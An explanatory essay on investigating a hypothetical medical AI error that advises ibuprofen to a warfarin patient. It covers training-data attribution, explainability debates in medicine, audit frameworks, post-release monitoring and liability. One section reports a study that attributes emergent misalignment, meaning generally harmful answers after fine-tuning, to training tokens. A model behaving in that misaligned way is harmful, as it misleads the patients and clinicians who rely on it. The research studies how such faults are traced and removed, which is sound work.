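The team must also find out how far the error extends. It could ask the model about naproxen and aspirin, ask about other blood thinners such as apixaban, and phrase questions in the everyday language that patients use. The highlights can help the team interpret the results. If the model has linked "warfarin" with "safe", errors should appear mainly in questions about warfarin. If it treats all painkillers like paracetamol, errors should also appear in questions about apixaban. Other hospitals that use the same version of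 the model need a warning before the team has finished.

Several people could have caught the error. The company could have tested a well-known drug interaction, and the hospital could have tried common prescribing questions before approving the tool. The doctor should have recognised the danger. A pharmacist might have stopped the sale, unless the patient bought the ibuprofen in a supermarket. The team can learn about these failures only from interviews, test records and hospital policies.

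### What a short list leaves out

A pharmacist can read a short list of words in a minute, and the company can test it by rewriting those words and retraining the model. A list of 5,000 words would be hard to dispute because it would be too long for anyone to read through.

However, a short list of tokens can omit most of the influence. *TAME* (2026) measured this for emergent misalignment, the general harmfulness that Kowal and colleagues studied. Attribution was highly concentrated in a Llama model, where the top 10% of the 409,330 tokens in the training replies received 50.5% of the total, but the top 1% received only 9.6%.

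Most of the top tokens were also nonmedical. Medical terms made up 2.9% of the tokens but received 0.44% of the attribution in the top 1%. Words that conveyed unwarranted certainty were over-represented. If the ibuprofen answer had a similar cause, the highlights might fall on phrases such as "perfectly fine", and a reviewer looking for drug names could dismiss them as noise.

Masking the top 40% of tokens reduced the rate of misaligned answers by a factor of 23 in Llama and 36 in Qwen, which is good evidence that the scores pick out tokens that contribute to the misalignment. But 40% is about 164,000 tokens, far too many for a reviewer to read. A wrong answer about one drug may come from a smaller share of tokens than a general change in behaviour does, so these proportions may not apply to the warfarin case.

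Readers can easily mistake a short list of highlighted tokens for a complete one. If the list shows "warfarin" and "safe", a reviewer will tend to infer a claim that connects them. An audit report should therefore state how many tokens the method scored and what share of the total influence the displayed tokens account for, counting positive and negative scores alike. If the share is 3%, the reviewer knows to examine more tokens.

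### Whether explanations can justify a decision

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that doctors should not rely on explanations to justify individual AI outputs. Holm (2023) sets out their position in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. Their objection to heatmaps resembles the neurosurgeons' complaint, and they add that doctors tend to fill the gap by assuming the model saw what they themselves see. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help developers build better systems. For use in care, they want thorough validation in many populations, with evidence that patients' health improves and that marginalised groups do not bear more of the harm.

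Supporters of validation often compare AI with drugs. Trials can show that a drug helps even when its mechanism is unknown, and doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone understood how it worked. A convincing mechanism can also mislead. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, believing this would stop the disease returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

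In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) also object, on grounds of accountability, to methods that explain a model by fitting a second, simpler model to its outputs. The explanation may have no causal connection to the real reasons for those outputs, and it leaves users with what they call "ersatz understanding". An investigator who relies on it could look in the wrong place for the source of a mistake. Modern systems also combine several opaque components, so the investigator would have to piece together several partial explanations.

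They make an exception for decisions about scarce resources, such as which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines. They would accept a somewhat less accurate model here if people can understand it from the start, because fairness requires clear rules set in advance.

These objections apply only partly to training-data attribution. Influence scores are approximations, but they come from the model's own gradients, not from a second model. Attribution also addresses training opacity, whereas heatmaps address inference opacity. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) distinguishes training opacity, where experts cannot tell how the training data produced the model's parameters, from inference opacity, where they cannot tell why an input led to an output.

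The objection about justification applies in full, because even a perfect account of how the paracetamol record led to the ibuprofen answer would give the doctor no reason to accept that answer. But Babic and colleagues allow that researchers may use approximate explanations to generate hypotheses for testing, or to improve a system. A developer who follows up an influence score with a retraining test is using the score as such a hypothesis.

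### What patients are owed

Critics of relying on validation alone reply that patients need reasons. Holm bases this argument on shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient weigh the options together. In one example, a validated but opaque model recommends removing both of a patient's breasts. A doctor who can say only that the model is usually right cannot explain why this option is better than a less drastic one, so the patient cannot weigh it properly. Accuracy figures also cannot settle the choice, because it depends partly on what the patient values.

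This is a good argument for giving patients medical reasons, but a weak one for showing them training records. The warfarin patient needs to hear that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding and that paracetamol is an alternative.

*The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (Ploug and Holm, 2025) lists questions that patients might reasonably ask about a diagnosis made with AI, including which alternatives the doctor considered, whether the doctor followed the AI's advice, how good the AI is, and whether its developer has a conflict of interest. A patient may ask because they want more certainty, were surprised by the result, or suspect that something went wrong. Common explanation methods identify the features that matter to a model but rarely show why it rejected the diagnosis the patient expected.

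A patient who distrusts a decision may need a way to contest it, possibly through a second opinion. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that "consent is not contestability" and that patients should be able to obtain human review or a further clinical assessment. Legal rights can fall short of this. According to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, European data protection law lets people express their view of an automated decision but does not require anyone to act on that view.

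Attribution would seldom help a patient contest a decision, because a second doctor can show that the ibuprofen advice is dangerous without knowing where it came from. Attribution might help if the patient suspects a conflict of interest. If the records behind a recommendation came mostly from a drug company's marketing, the patient would have good reason to distrust it, even if it sounded reasonable.

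Hatherley and colleagues defend imperfect explanations more broadly, arguing that human experts also give reasons that differ from the process that produced their judgement, and patients rely on them anyway. An explanation can still be useful if it helps a doctor predict how the output would change for a different patient. They recommend combining explanations with information about who built the system, what data they used and how reliable the system is. The comparison with human experts is limited, though, because a patient can question a doctor whose reasons sound wrong, and a medical board can discipline that doctor.

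Validation is the better basis for deciding whether a hospital should use a tool. But a model can pass a good trial and still be wrong about warfarin, since no trial covers every question doctors might type. After such a failure, the trial's average result does not help the developer find the fault, and the patient still deserves an account of what happened.

### Audits, reports and monitoring

Two of the three critics, Ghassemi and Oakden-Rayner, also helped design a procedure for finding faults. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, describe five stages:

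1. **Scoping.** The auditor defines what the system is for and how it should affect care.
2. **Mapping.** The auditor lists the ways in which the system and the clinical task around it could fail, and ranks the risks by severity, frequency and how easily staff would notice them.
3. **Collecting evidence.** This includes descriptions of the data, details of the model and its version, and earlier test results.
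4. **Testing.** The auditor examines known errors, compares groups of patients and tries deliberately difficult cases.
5. **Reflection.** The auditor and others decide whether the system is safe enough to keep using, and what to change.

In their example, an audit of a system that detects hip fractures, the overall error rate was 2.5%. While examining the errors, the auditor noticed many patients with abnormal bones or joints. Further labelling showed an error rate of 50% in that group. The auditor found this pattern without tracing any error to a training image.

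Liu and colleagues consider access to the complete training data a low priority, because a model's errors on its training data often have little to do with its errors in use. They would rather have a datasheet describing how the developer collected and labelled the data, and a way to run new cases through the model. That seems right for finding the ibuprofen error, since a single test question would expose it. Training data become more useful once the developer has to decide how to correct the error.

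Attribution has a larger role in one part of the framework, where Liu and colleagues also count a correct output as an error if it clearly comes from a flawed process, because the flaw is likely to cause wrong outputs later. Approving paracetamol only because the model links "warfarin" with "safe" would already count as an error. Ordinary testing would mark that answer correct, but the highlighted words might prompt someone to ask about ibuprofen before a patient came to harm.

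The framework also separates what each party can do. A developer can retrain the model with more examples like those it got wrong, or narrow its intended use. A hospital can add human checks, restrict the tool or withdraw it. The two can agree in advance on a "hard stop", a minimum performance level below which the hospital immediately stops using the system. In the warfarin case, the hospital could block questions about drug interactions on the first day and leave the search for causes to the developer.

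Liu and colleagues want hospitals to report near misses as well. If a pharmacist catches the ibuprofen advice in time, the hospital should still report it, because another hospital may have no pharmacist checking. They leave open who should carry out the audits, since few people have both the clinical and the technical skills.

Monitoring has to continue after release. *State of the AI* describes a radiology team that in spring 2024 began writing a separate monitoring plan for each of its algorithms. The plans cover performance targets and possible hazards, and staff also monitor the systems that route images to and from the algorithms. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) proposes adapting the methods that regulators and companies use to track drug side effects. *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology*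 (Pan, 2026) recommends logging each case in which a clinician overrides the AI and what happened to the patient. Such a log could show that doctors at one hospital had been rejecting the ibuprofen advice for months.

All of this depends on version records. If the company updates the model and discards the old weights, the review team can no longer reproduce the answer or compute influence scores for it.

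### Who is liable

Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, says that in most US states healthcare providers are liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool they use. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) also reports that he described a "standoff" between hospitals and leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. Utah is considering shared liability, and Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, has obtained malpractice insurance. These are one executive's remarks, not court rulings, and the law may develop differently from state to state.

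The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants to move liability away from doctors and argues that accountability should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the AMA's recent framework gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) adds that the framework targets indemnification clauses, the contract terms that decide who pays for a claim.

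In November 2026, the AMA called for laws to protect physicians who use AI products as intended. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that it also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. Hospitals, insurers and vendors that require a particular product would be responsible for its harmful errors under the AMA's proposal. The AMA represents doctors, so it unsurprisingly wants to shield them, but linking liability to control is sensible because a doctor cannot inspect the company's training data.

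Doctors who reject AI advice may also be more likely to lose a malpractice suit, according to research reported in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). If so, a doctor who doubts the ibuprofen answer has a reason to follow it anyway, which weakens one of the main protections against a wrong answer.

In the warfarin case, most of the evidence about each party would come from ordinary records:

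| Party | What a review or court might ask | Main evidence | What attribution could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Should the doctor have recognised the interaction? | Patient's notes, saved question and answer | Nothing |
| Hospital | Did it test the tool, require its use or ignore earlier reports? | Approval tests, policies, incident reports | Very little |
| Company that fine-tuned the model | Did it test common interactions and disclose the tool's limits? | Test results, instructions, version and data logs | Whether its own records contributed, if retraining confirms it |
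| Supplier of the original model | Did the error exist before fine-tuning, and did the supplier disclose known limits? | Tests of the original model, documentation | Leads in the pretraining data, if the supplier gives access |

Even a confirmed link to the paracetamol record would not prove that the company was careless, because the record was sound. The company's failure to test a common and dangerous drug combination would be stronger evidence, and a lawyer could establish that failure from the test results alone. A court should also be wary of a ranking that one party produced for its own defence, since different attribution methods can identify different records.

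Attribution would matter most in a dispute between the two companies over who should pay. Retraining tests and arguments over data access could take months, and the patient should not have to wait for them. The saved answer, the doctor's notes and the hospital admission already show what happened to the patient. A hospital or its insurer could compensate the patient first and recover the money from the companies later, if the contracts allow it.
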